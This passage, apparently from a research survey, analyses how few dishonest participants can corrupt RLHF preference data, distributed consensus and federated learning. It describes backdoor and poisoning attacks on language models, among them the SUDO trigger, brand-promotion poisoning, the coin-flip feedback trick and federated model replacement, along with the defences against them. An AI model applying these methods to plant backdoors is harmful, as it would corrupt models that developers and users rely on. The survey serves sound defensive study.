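where π is the probability that the model in training writes that answer, π₀ is the probability that its starting version does, and β is a constant. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In simple models, a single false label can do only limited damage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, at most 2β, throughout training. An attacker must therefore reverse at least *g*/2β labels to move the model to a chosen target, where *g* is the size of the clean comparisons' total gradient at that target and measures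 how strongly they would move the model away from it. Doubling the number of comparisons of the same kind doubles *g*, so this minimum stays the same share of the comparisons. Comparisons on unrelated topics add little to *g* if the target leaves the model's behaviour on those topics unchanged.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that an attacker who adds new pairs can succeed with a number proportional to the clean data. This is a loose upper limit on the number needed, though Yang and colleagues cite it as the number itself. For single-turn answers and a target reward model with parameters of length 1, one of the formulas gives about seven poisoned pairs for every clean one. The corresponding lower limit for DPO shrinks as the clean data grow, so these results don't rule out an attack with a small fixed number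 of pairs.

### Ten votes or one rater

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and split 60 to 40. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If ten of the 60 switch sides, the gap falls to zero. With 1,000 raters and the same split, 100 would have to switch, so closing the gap takes a tenth of the raters in both cases.

If each pair has only one rating, one rater decides the label of every pair they see. Anthropic collected a widely used dataset of harmless and harmful answers this way, according to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes two other datasets, PRISM, in which no two people rate the same item, and MultiPref, which has four ratings for each of 10,461 comparisons. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers images, collected between 9 and 19 ratings per pair.

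Repeated ratings help a lot when dishonest raters are a small minority. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest, pairs go to raters at random, and honest raters always agree. Dishonest raters then decide 5% of pairs if each pair gets one rating, 0.7% if it gets three, and about 0.003% if it gets nine.

But a reward model also learns from similar pairs, so a rater's influence depends on their share of the ratings on the whole topic. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 200 of them on one topic, and one rater supplied 150 of those 200, that rater contributed 0.15% of the data but 75% of the evidence on the topic. As with the mislabelled huskies, adding data on other subjects would lower the rater's share of the dataset but not their share of the topic.

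More honest comparisons on the same topic would help, but if honest raters sometimes disagree, the developer needs more than 150 of them to offset the dishonest rater's 150. If honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and the dishonest rater never does, votes for the better and worse answers tie at 250 honest comparisons, because 0.8 × 250 = 0.2 × 250 + 150. The developer has 50, so it needs 200 more to reach a tie.

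### How many people do the rating?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. If they had shared the work equally, each would have labeled about 2.5% of the data.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that spread the work much more widely, across 3,603 raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. The busiest completed 249 conversations, or around 640 comparisons at the median rater's ratio of comparisons to conversations. Since at least half of the raters made 67 or more comparisons, the dataset must contain at least 120,000, and the busiest rater supplied at most about 0.5% of them.

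These totals don't show whether any rater dominated a particular topic. The project asked raters to talk about something related to their values, so one person could have returned to the same subject many times. Outsiders often can't tell whether this happened in a dataset. *Whose Gold?* reports that HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them, and that datasets with several ratings per item rarely keep each rater's labels.

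### Poisoned comparisons

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater by adding the trigger SUDO to prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversing the labels. They wanted a chatbot that would obey any harmful request containing the trigger.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned two preference datasets without using a trigger, one with 43,835 comparisons from Anthropic and one with 348,718 built from Reddit votes. They added pairs in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer.

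*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data that taught them to mention a name, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 212 | 0.5% | Safe answer scored higher in 42.5% of triggered tests, down from 73.3% |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | About 2,100 | 5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
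| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 2,000 | 4.4% | Reward model chose the planted answer over the raters' favourite in 88% of tests, up from 22% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 3,500 | 1.0% | The same measure rose from 65% to 90% |
| Fu and colleagues, Anthropic data | About 4,800 | 3% | Mentions of the planted name rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

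The last count assumes the full public training set of about 161,000 pairs. At the workloads in the 3,603-rater project, about three typical raters would produce 212 comparisons. Producing 2,100 would take about 32 typical raters, or three or four raters as busy as the busiest one.

The chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model because a rater can't choose the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The chatbot has to produce harmful text itself before the poisoned reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr found that a 3% poisoning rate worked with two passes of reinforcement learning, though less well than 5% with one pass. They concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the run with two passes had only about 1,300 different poisoned prompts, compared with 2,100 at 5%, so the result fits a threshold in the number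 of different poisoned prompts just as well.

In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, later training amplified the attack. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on the answers they kept. If 5.3% of a model's answers mention the target favourably, about 82% of batches of 32 contain at least one that does. A reward model that reliably scores those answers highest can therefore make them common in a single round. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset.

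In two of their runs, they added the same mix of 2,000 poisoned pairs to the Anthropic data and to the Reddit data, which were eight times as large. The reward model's preference for planted answers rose from 22% to 88% on the Anthropic data but only from 65% to 79% on the Reddit data. The smaller rise on the larger dataset is consistent with clean data diluting the poison. But the datasets also differ in style, length and subject, and the unpoisoned reward models started from very different places, so the comparison can't settle whether the count or the proportion is the better unit.

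Fu and colleagues varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the name's frequency rises linearly with the share. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the curve puts the frequency at 0.061% with no poison and 0.070% with 0.1% poison. This small increase seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The count of poisoned examples rose with the share throughout, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of the share either.

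DPO may be easier to attack because it has no separate reinforcement learning stage. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that a backdoor needed 0.5% of the data under DPO, compared with at least 4% under the older method.

More recent results are mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the DPO pairs gave an attack success rate of 30% for one model and 7% for another, even though both had learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and a model can do this without becoming likely to write the preferred answer.

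An attacker may also do more damage with a small share of labels by choosing which ones to reverse. *SAFER* (2025) reports that reversing 0.5% to 5% of labels, selected for their relevance to safety, made a reward model worse at judging safety but had little effect on how well it judged ordinary chat.

### Can one user change a model?

Companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users give. These users can't write the chatbot's answers, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around this. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then gives the reply a thumbs-up if it is false.

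The simulation used a 7-billion-parameter open model and a method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% of two-option questions, up from 5%. Adding the target question to the coin-flip prompt raised the rate to 65%.

Of the experiments described here, only theirs varied the amount of clean data independently. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time without poison and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suspect that ordinary feedback hardly counteracts the poison because the feedback concerns other topics. This explanation fits the earlier argument about relevant clean data, but they didn't test it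 by adding correct answers about financial news.

The experiment doesn't show that one user can change a deployed chatbot. In a product that collects ten million ratings, 100 ratings would be 0.001% of the data, about a thousandth of the lowest share in that comparison. The researchers tested the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, which gave the false reply 43% of the time, but they did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They also did not test whether a company's filters would accept 100 similar ratings from one account.

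The attack was also much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False claims about the invented animal and the news did not appear even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce. It appeared in 60% of solutions after 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, perhaps because the model could already write it.

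When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, the model chose the false option 11% of the time. They call this comparable to the original method, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

These attacks work only on training that uses outside ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a program checks the answers, there are no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt.

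### Honest disagreement and strategic rating

A developer can't simply discard raters who disagree with the majority, since many of them are honest. Even when trained on unpoisoned data, Rando and Tramèr's reward model matched the rater's choice in only about 73% of test cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people judged related items in a dataset about harm. Consistency varied along a continuum, so there was no separate group of bad raters to remove.

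Other raters misreport their sincere opinions to get their way. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A, B and C, and all think C is the worst. A beats B by 51 votes to 49. When everyone rates every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by total wins, so A comes first with 151 wins to B's 149. If three of B's supporters falsely rate C above A, A falls to 148 wins and B comes first. Those raters have changed three of the 300 labels and none of the votes between A and B.

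*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't affect anyone's actual interests.

Under a *strategyproof* method, honest rating is always a rater's best choice. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any such method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

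They propose a compromise that fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median of each parameter. This greatly limits what one rater can achieve by lying, but it needs a lot of data from each person. With *k* raters, *n* comparisons from each and *d* parameters, their bound on the loss of average satisfaction is roughly

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

multiplied by factors for how well the data cover the relevant answers. Doubling the number of raters means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. For 3,603 raters with 67 comparisons each, that term is about 440 even with a single parameter, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The method also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently.

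A median can hide a minority's strong objections. Suppose 70 raters value a change at +1 and 30 value it at −10. The mean is −2.3, which counts against the change, but the median is +1. MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate this method, and an obvious way to try is to exaggerate a grievance. A developer who wants to give weight to strong minority objections therefore has to accept some risk that people will invent them.

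### Guarantees against false labels

Guarantees for methods that defend against false labels usually depend on the share of labels that are false. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses Huber's model, in which a share ε of the data is corrupted. Its bound on lost performance is nearly proportional to ε when the data cover all situations well, but proportional to ε^(1/4) when coverage is weaker. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives √ε as the best rate from related work with limited coverage. At 0.15% corruption, √ε is about 0.04 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.20, ignoring the constants in the bounds. These bounds can therefore allow a substantial loss from a tiny share of false labels when there are too few honest data about situations that matter.

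*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from a count instead, with a method that tolerates up to *K* reversed labels anywhere in the dataset. The method removes the *K* pairs whose two answers differ most in the model's features, because their labels could have the most influence. An attacker can't change this ranking by reversing labels. However, the method removes these pairs even if every label is honest, and some of them may be the clearest evidence of an unusual view.

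The guarantee starts from a count of false labels, but the bound on how far the attack and the defence can distort the push on the model is proportional to *K*/*N*, so adding any data while *K* stays fixed lowers it. To bound the change in the model itself, Yang and colleagues divide by a measure of how firmly the data constrain the model in the direction where they constrain it least. If only 200 of 100,000 comparisons bear on a topic, that measure is at most proportional to 200/100,000. With 150 false labels, the 100,000 cancels out and the bound depends on 150/200, so adding comparisons on other topics doesn't lower it.

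## How many faulty machines can a distributed system tolerate?

Machines that must agree on a decision by exchanging ordinary messages can tolerate faults in fewer than a third of the group. If a server combines the machines' results, it can tolerate faults in fewer than half of them by taking the median, but none by taking a plain average. Tolerating this many faults protects a system only if faults are unlikely to strike many machines at once.

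### The Byzantine generals

Engineers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different partners. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

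With three generals, one traitor is enough to make reliable agreement impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, but Lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. If B is the traitor, the commander is loyal and A must obey him and attack. If the commander is the traitor, he gave the lieutenants different orders and B is telling the truth. A cannot tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. But in the second case, the commander has told B to retreat, and A tells B that the order was to attack. By the same reasoning, B must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

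A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true versions each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

The same limit applies to larger groups. If some method let 300 generals agree despite 100 traitors among them, three generals could each play the parts of 100 and so agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement among *n* participants, *f* of them faulty, therefore requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues also gave a method that works whenever this condition holds.

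Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. B can no longer invent a retreat order, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. Both lieutenants then hold the same two orders and can apply the same rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. The loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. But if the group decides by majority vote, its loyal members must still outnumber the traitors.

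The result for signatures also assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Without that assumption, a machine cannot wait for all *n* replies, because the *f* faulty machines may never answer. It must act on *n* − *f* replies, and up to *f* of those may be faulty, since the machines that haven't replied may be honest but slow. Honest replies are sure to outnumber faulty ones only if *n* − *f* is more than 2*f*, which again gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) applies this to training without a central server. With ten machines, three of them faulty, each machine combines seven updates, of which at most three are bad.

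### Choosing the number of faults

The theorem describes a proportion, but engineers usually choose a number of faults to tolerate, *f*, and then buy enough machines to tolerate that many. Tolerating one fault requires four machines, tolerating two requires seven, and tolerating ten requires 31. A system with five or six machines still tolerates only one fault.

When a system is split into small groups, an attacker needs only a few machines. Suppose a company runs 1,000 separate groups of four machines, each looking after different records. An attacker who controls two machines in one group, or 0.05% of the company's 4,000 machines, can break agreement in that group.

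Larger groups are safer but must exchange more messages. In the original method, the last round alone takes 6 messages with four generals, 120 with seven and 3,024 with ten. Newer protocols need a total number of messages roughly proportional to the square of the group's size.

### Averages, medians and Krum

Developers also train a single model across many machines. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each machine computes a parameter update from its own data, and the server combines the updates.

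*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one faulty machine can force any result it likes if the server averages the machines' proposals. Suppose nine honest machines each propose +1 for some parameter and an attacker wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. With 1,000 machines, the attacker would send a more extreme number.

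Other *aggregation rules*, the methods by which a server combines contributions, resist this. Suppose seven machines propose values for one parameter. The five honest values are 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 0.96, and two attackers both send −10. The plain average is −2.17, so the parameter would move the wrong way. Three common alternatives give much better results:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each parameter separately, which here is 0.8.
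- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* takes a trimmed mean of each parameter. Discarding two values at each end leaves 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 0.83.
- *Krum* picks one machine's entire update. With *m* machines, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its *m* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and chooses the lowest score. Here it uses three neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of the seven, while each −10 scores about 231.

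Krum ignores distant updates because colluders could otherwise exploit them. If it counted the distances to all the other updates, one attacker could send −100 and the other could send −15.87, which would then be the average of all seven values. The server would choose −15.87 because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

Krum's guarantee requires *m* > 2*f* + 2, where *m* is the number of machines and *f* is the number of attackers, so tolerating two attackers takes at least seven machines. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a small change to the rule extends the guarantee to any number of attackers below half the machines.

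### Bad machines and chance

A robust rule limits the damage from bad machines but doesn't remove it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied *m* machines with *n* training examples each, all from the same source, when a share α of the machines is bad. They proved that for a standard class of problems no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

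α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*),

ignoring constants. The second term is the ordinary effect of chance with *nm* examples. The first comes from the bad machines. Honest machines differ from one another by about 1/√*n*, because each sees only *n* examples, and a bad machine can hide a lie of about that size among them. The trimmed mean achieves this error apart from logarithmic factors, and so does the median if each machine has at least about as many examples as there are machines.

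If *k* machines are bad, α is *k*/*m*, and the two terms are equal when *k* = √*m*.

| Machines | Bad machines needed to match chance | Share of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |

This is the same square-root pattern as for an average of bounded values. Giving every machine more data leaves the threshold unchanged because it reduces both terms by the same factor. Adding honest machines helps against a fixed number of bad ones, since their term, *k*/(*m*√*n*), shrinks as *m* grows. But if 5% of machines are bad regardless of the total, adding machines never brings the error below about 0.05/√*n*.

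Yin and colleagues tested the rules by dividing the MNIST digits among 40 machines, two of which learned from wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. Two is well below √40, or about six, so the bound would suggest a small loss under the robust rules.

The guarantees for both rules depend on how the honest updates are distributed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if those updates can be very skewed or contain many extreme values, the error may grow with √(α*d*), where *d* is the number of parameters. That makes the guarantee much weaker for large models.

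### When honest machines disagree

The bound also assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same source. More data then brings their updates closer together, which makes malicious updates easier to detect. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their updates will differ however much data they collect.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when honest machines hold different data, some error remains no matter how much computing is used, because the server can't distinguish an attacker's update from that of an honest machine with unusual data. In the worst case, this error is proportional to αζ², where α is the share of faulty machines and ζ² measures how far the honest machines' updates differ. Adding machines therefore reduces the error if the number of faulty ones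 stays the same, but not if their share does.

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. If 50 machines hold −1 and 51 hold +1, the average is close to zero but the median is +1. In one experiment, 20 honest machines held different digits, some much rarer than others. Accuracy was 98.8% with averaging, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. The models trained with the robust rules had learned the common digits but not the rest.

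Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 machines copy the updates of one honest machine. Accuracy was 92.7% with averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. A server can't filter out such copies by looking for unusual values, because they are real updates. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying these rules raised accuracy to 78.6% with the median and 53.2% with Krum. But one bad machine corrupts its pair's average, so the share of bad inputs can double.

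The lower limit on the error does not apply when a model is large enough to fit every honest machine's data at once. The honest updates then all shrink towards zero late in training, so an attacker's updates stand out, and the server can reach the correct solution if the share of bad machines is small enough.

Attackers can also stay within the normal spread of honest updates. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) found that when about a fifth of 51 machines shifted their updates slightly in the same direction, they did more damage under Krum and the trimmed mean than under plain averaging. The median has a similar weakness. It protects against large errors, but small ones can shift it somewhat more than they shift a plain average. With 20% bad data, the median rises by the 0.32 standard deviations mentioned earlier whether the bad values are 1,000 standard deviations too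 high or only one. A plain average rises by 200 standard deviations in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

A small error matters most when honest machines barely agree on the direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest machines send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two bad ones send −4 and −2. The honest machines' average is +0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so training moves the wrong way.

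### One attacker with many identities

These thresholds apply to identities, such as accounts or network addresses, and one attacker may have many. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that if each faulty participant can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a share of about φ/*g* of faulty participants. Suppose 1,000 honest people each have one account in a system that needs more than two thirds of its accounts to be honest. One person who opens 500 accounts controls a third of the 1,500 and can defeat the system.

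The usual way to stop one attacker from posing as many participants is to have a trusted authority check who is behind each identity. A system could instead make every identity solve a difficult puzzle, but an attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest participant can still support 500 identities. All the identities must also solve their puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can use one computer to solve them in turn. Fake identities are a minor problem in a company's own data centre, because the company knows which machines it bought, but they are much harder to prevent in a system that anyone on the internet can join.

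### Shared faults

Using enough machines to tolerate *f* faults works well when faults are independent. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of failing before anyone can repair it. The table shows the chance that a group suffers more faults than it can tolerate, first with independent faults alone and then with an added 0.1% chance of a software bug that affects every machine at once.

| Machines | Faults tolerated | Independent faults only | With a possible shared bug |
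|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.10% |

Going from four machines to ten makes the group about 300 times less likely to fail from independent faults, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared bug. Likewise, a hundred copies of one language model count as roughly one participant if the same misleading web page fools them all.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *m* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models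 never raises that number above 1.3. At 0.2, which is within the human range, the limit is five.

Majority voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models in the group. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

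Choosing only the most accurate models may increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among those that share a developer or a base model. An operator who wants independent votes may therefore have to include some less accurate models.

### Agreement among language-model agents

Language models often fail to reach agreement even when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents exchange messages to try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. A run succeeded if the honest agents all ended with the same number, at least one of them had started with it, and at least two thirds of the group voted to stop within 50 rounds.

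With no faulty agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Just warning the larger model that saboteurs might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may do better.

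Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. Even one sharply reduced the success rate, mostly because the agents ran out of time; they rarely settled on a bad number. The generals' theorem does not explain this, because eight honest agents are enough to cope with up to three saboteurs, and these saboteurs had to send everyone the same message, so they could not use the traitorous commander's trick. The agents struggled because they were improvising a procedure in conversation. Ordinary software running a standard protocol could guarantee agreement, though not a correct answer.

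*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of seven language-model agents remained fairly reliable with six faulty members, well beyond the classical limit of one third. The groups answered mathematics problems correctly 70% to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

But the "faulty" agents in that test were weaker models trying to answer correctly. Before any discussion, the agents averaged 63% to 71% on the mathematics questions. If six of them had always answered wrongly, the average could not have exceeded 14%. Each task also had only ten questions, which the team had chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. The result shows that agents can benefit from talking to a better-informed agent, which is much easier than resisting six that deliberately give wrong answers.

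In a further experiment, all six faulty agents out of seven did start with wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to confident agents, measuring confidence from each model's internal activity, and every agent ended with the right answer when all seven could talk to each other. This method requires trustworthy access to every agent's internal activity, because an attacker who runs one of the agents could report whatever confidence would win the vote.

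## Can one malicious participant corrupt federated learning?

One malicious participant can plant a backdoor in a single round if the server averages updates of any size. If the server caps the size of each update, an attacker usually needs to control many participants, take part in many rounds, or choose a target that rarely appears in honest participants' data.

In *federated learning*, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. For example, a phone keyboard can learn to predict the next word from what people type while their messages stay on their phones. Training proceeds in rounds, as in the previous section, but the server usually selects only some of the devices, called *clients*, for each round. Each selected client trains the current model on its own data and returns an *update*, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server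 then adds the average of the updates to the model.

### The averaging formula

If *m* clients hold equal amounts of data and return the updates Δ₁ to Δ_m, the model's parameters change from *w* to

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_m)/*m*.

As the earlier example with ten machines showed, one participant can force any average by sending an extreme enough value. In federated learning, an attacker who wants the parameters to become *x* can send *m*(*x* − *w*) late in training, when the honest updates are small and largely cancel out. Averaging divides the attacker's update by *m*, leaving *x* − *w*, and adding this to the current parameters *w* gives approximately *x*.

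*Clipping* prevents this by limiting the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server sets a maximum length *M* and shrinks any longer update to that length. One client can then move the model by at most *M*/*m*, and *a* colluding clients by at most *aM*/*m*, so the limit on their influence is proportional to their share of the round. If *M* is too high, attackers can still have more than their share of influence, because they can send updates of length *M* when most honest updates are shorter.

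### Attacks by a single client

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) tested the multiplication trick, which it calls *model replacement*, against servers with no cap. One test used a word predictor trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted it to complete sentences such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. Another test used an image classifier with 100 clients, ten selected per round. The attacker made it label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds.

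One attacker participating in a single round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%. The accuracy then declined as honest clients continued training the model, but even a fairly weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded faster, probably because honest users' posts contained similar sentences. Backdoors planted early in training also faded quickly.

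Eight attackers among the Reddit users achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of the eight about once in that time. Attackers who poisoned their data but otherwise trained normally needed far larger groups. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in their introduction and as 2.5% of users, or about 2,000, in their results. The server would select members of those groups about 48 and 250 times, respectively.

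Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, also studied a single attacker among ten or 100 clients, over at most 40 or 50 rounds. They mainly tried to make the model classify one photograph of a sandal as a sneaker. When all ten clients took part in every round, the model confidently gave the wrong answer after three rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this attacker has to take part in every round, because the model soon forgets the wrong label.

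### Clipping and noise

A group including Google researchers replied with a test they considered more realistic. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attackers tried to make it mistake 30 particular people's 7s for 1s. Unlike in the earlier tests, honest clients could have correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

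The attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. With 3.3% malicious, the server selected about one attacker per round, and with 0.33%, about one every ten rounds. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the updates made up for that.

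Clipping works less well on some tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 photographs, but only to between 60% and 70% on Reddit comments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tested clipping with 1,000 clients per round, and their attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. If clients are sampled at random, an attacker would have to control 5% of all clients to expect 50 in a round, or 50,000 out of a million.

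### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attack of the Tails* that attackers can get around these defences by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. They tested five tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 clients, of which 10 to 100 were selected per round. In one task, the attacker trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training set contained aeroplanes, but none in Southwest's colours.

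With one attack every ten rounds, attackers who could write their own updates got past every defence tested, including clipping. Attackers who could only poison their data also got past clipping, but Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, usually stopped them. However, Krum also rejected honest clients who had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes.

One task was nearly the same as Sun and colleagues' task, with 3,383 clients, 30 per round, and an attacker who relabelled 7s as 1s. But these 7s came from old Swedish church records, in a handwriting style missing from the honest clients' data. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as Wang and colleagues gave honest clients more of the rare examples with correct labels, although it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. The effect of clipping therefore depends partly on whether honest clients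 have relevant clean data that can correct the model.

### How often attackers take part

Suppose a system has *N* clients, of which *k* are malicious, and selects *m* at random in each round. The chance that a round includes at least one attacker is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*.

If 100 of one million clients are malicious and the server randomly selects 1,000 clients per round, the chance that a given round includes at least one attacker is about 9.5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the attackers make about 100 contributions, spread over about 95 rounds.

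Without a cap, any of those contributions could plant a working backdoor, so the threat depends largely on how long each backdoor lasts. If each works for 20 rounds before the model forgets it, at least one will be active about 86% of the time, compared with 39% if each lasts five rounds. A lone attacker among the million has a 63% chance of being selected at least once in 1,000 rounds, but a backdoor lasting 20 rounds would be active only about 2% of the time. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a single client's backdoor may gradually vanish as the model forgets.

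With a cap, the calculation is different. Over *R* rounds, attackers make about *Rmk*/*N* contributions, each of which moves the model by at most *M*/*m*. The most they can move it in total is therefore about

(*Rmk*/*N*) × (*M*/*m*) = *RMk*/*N*.

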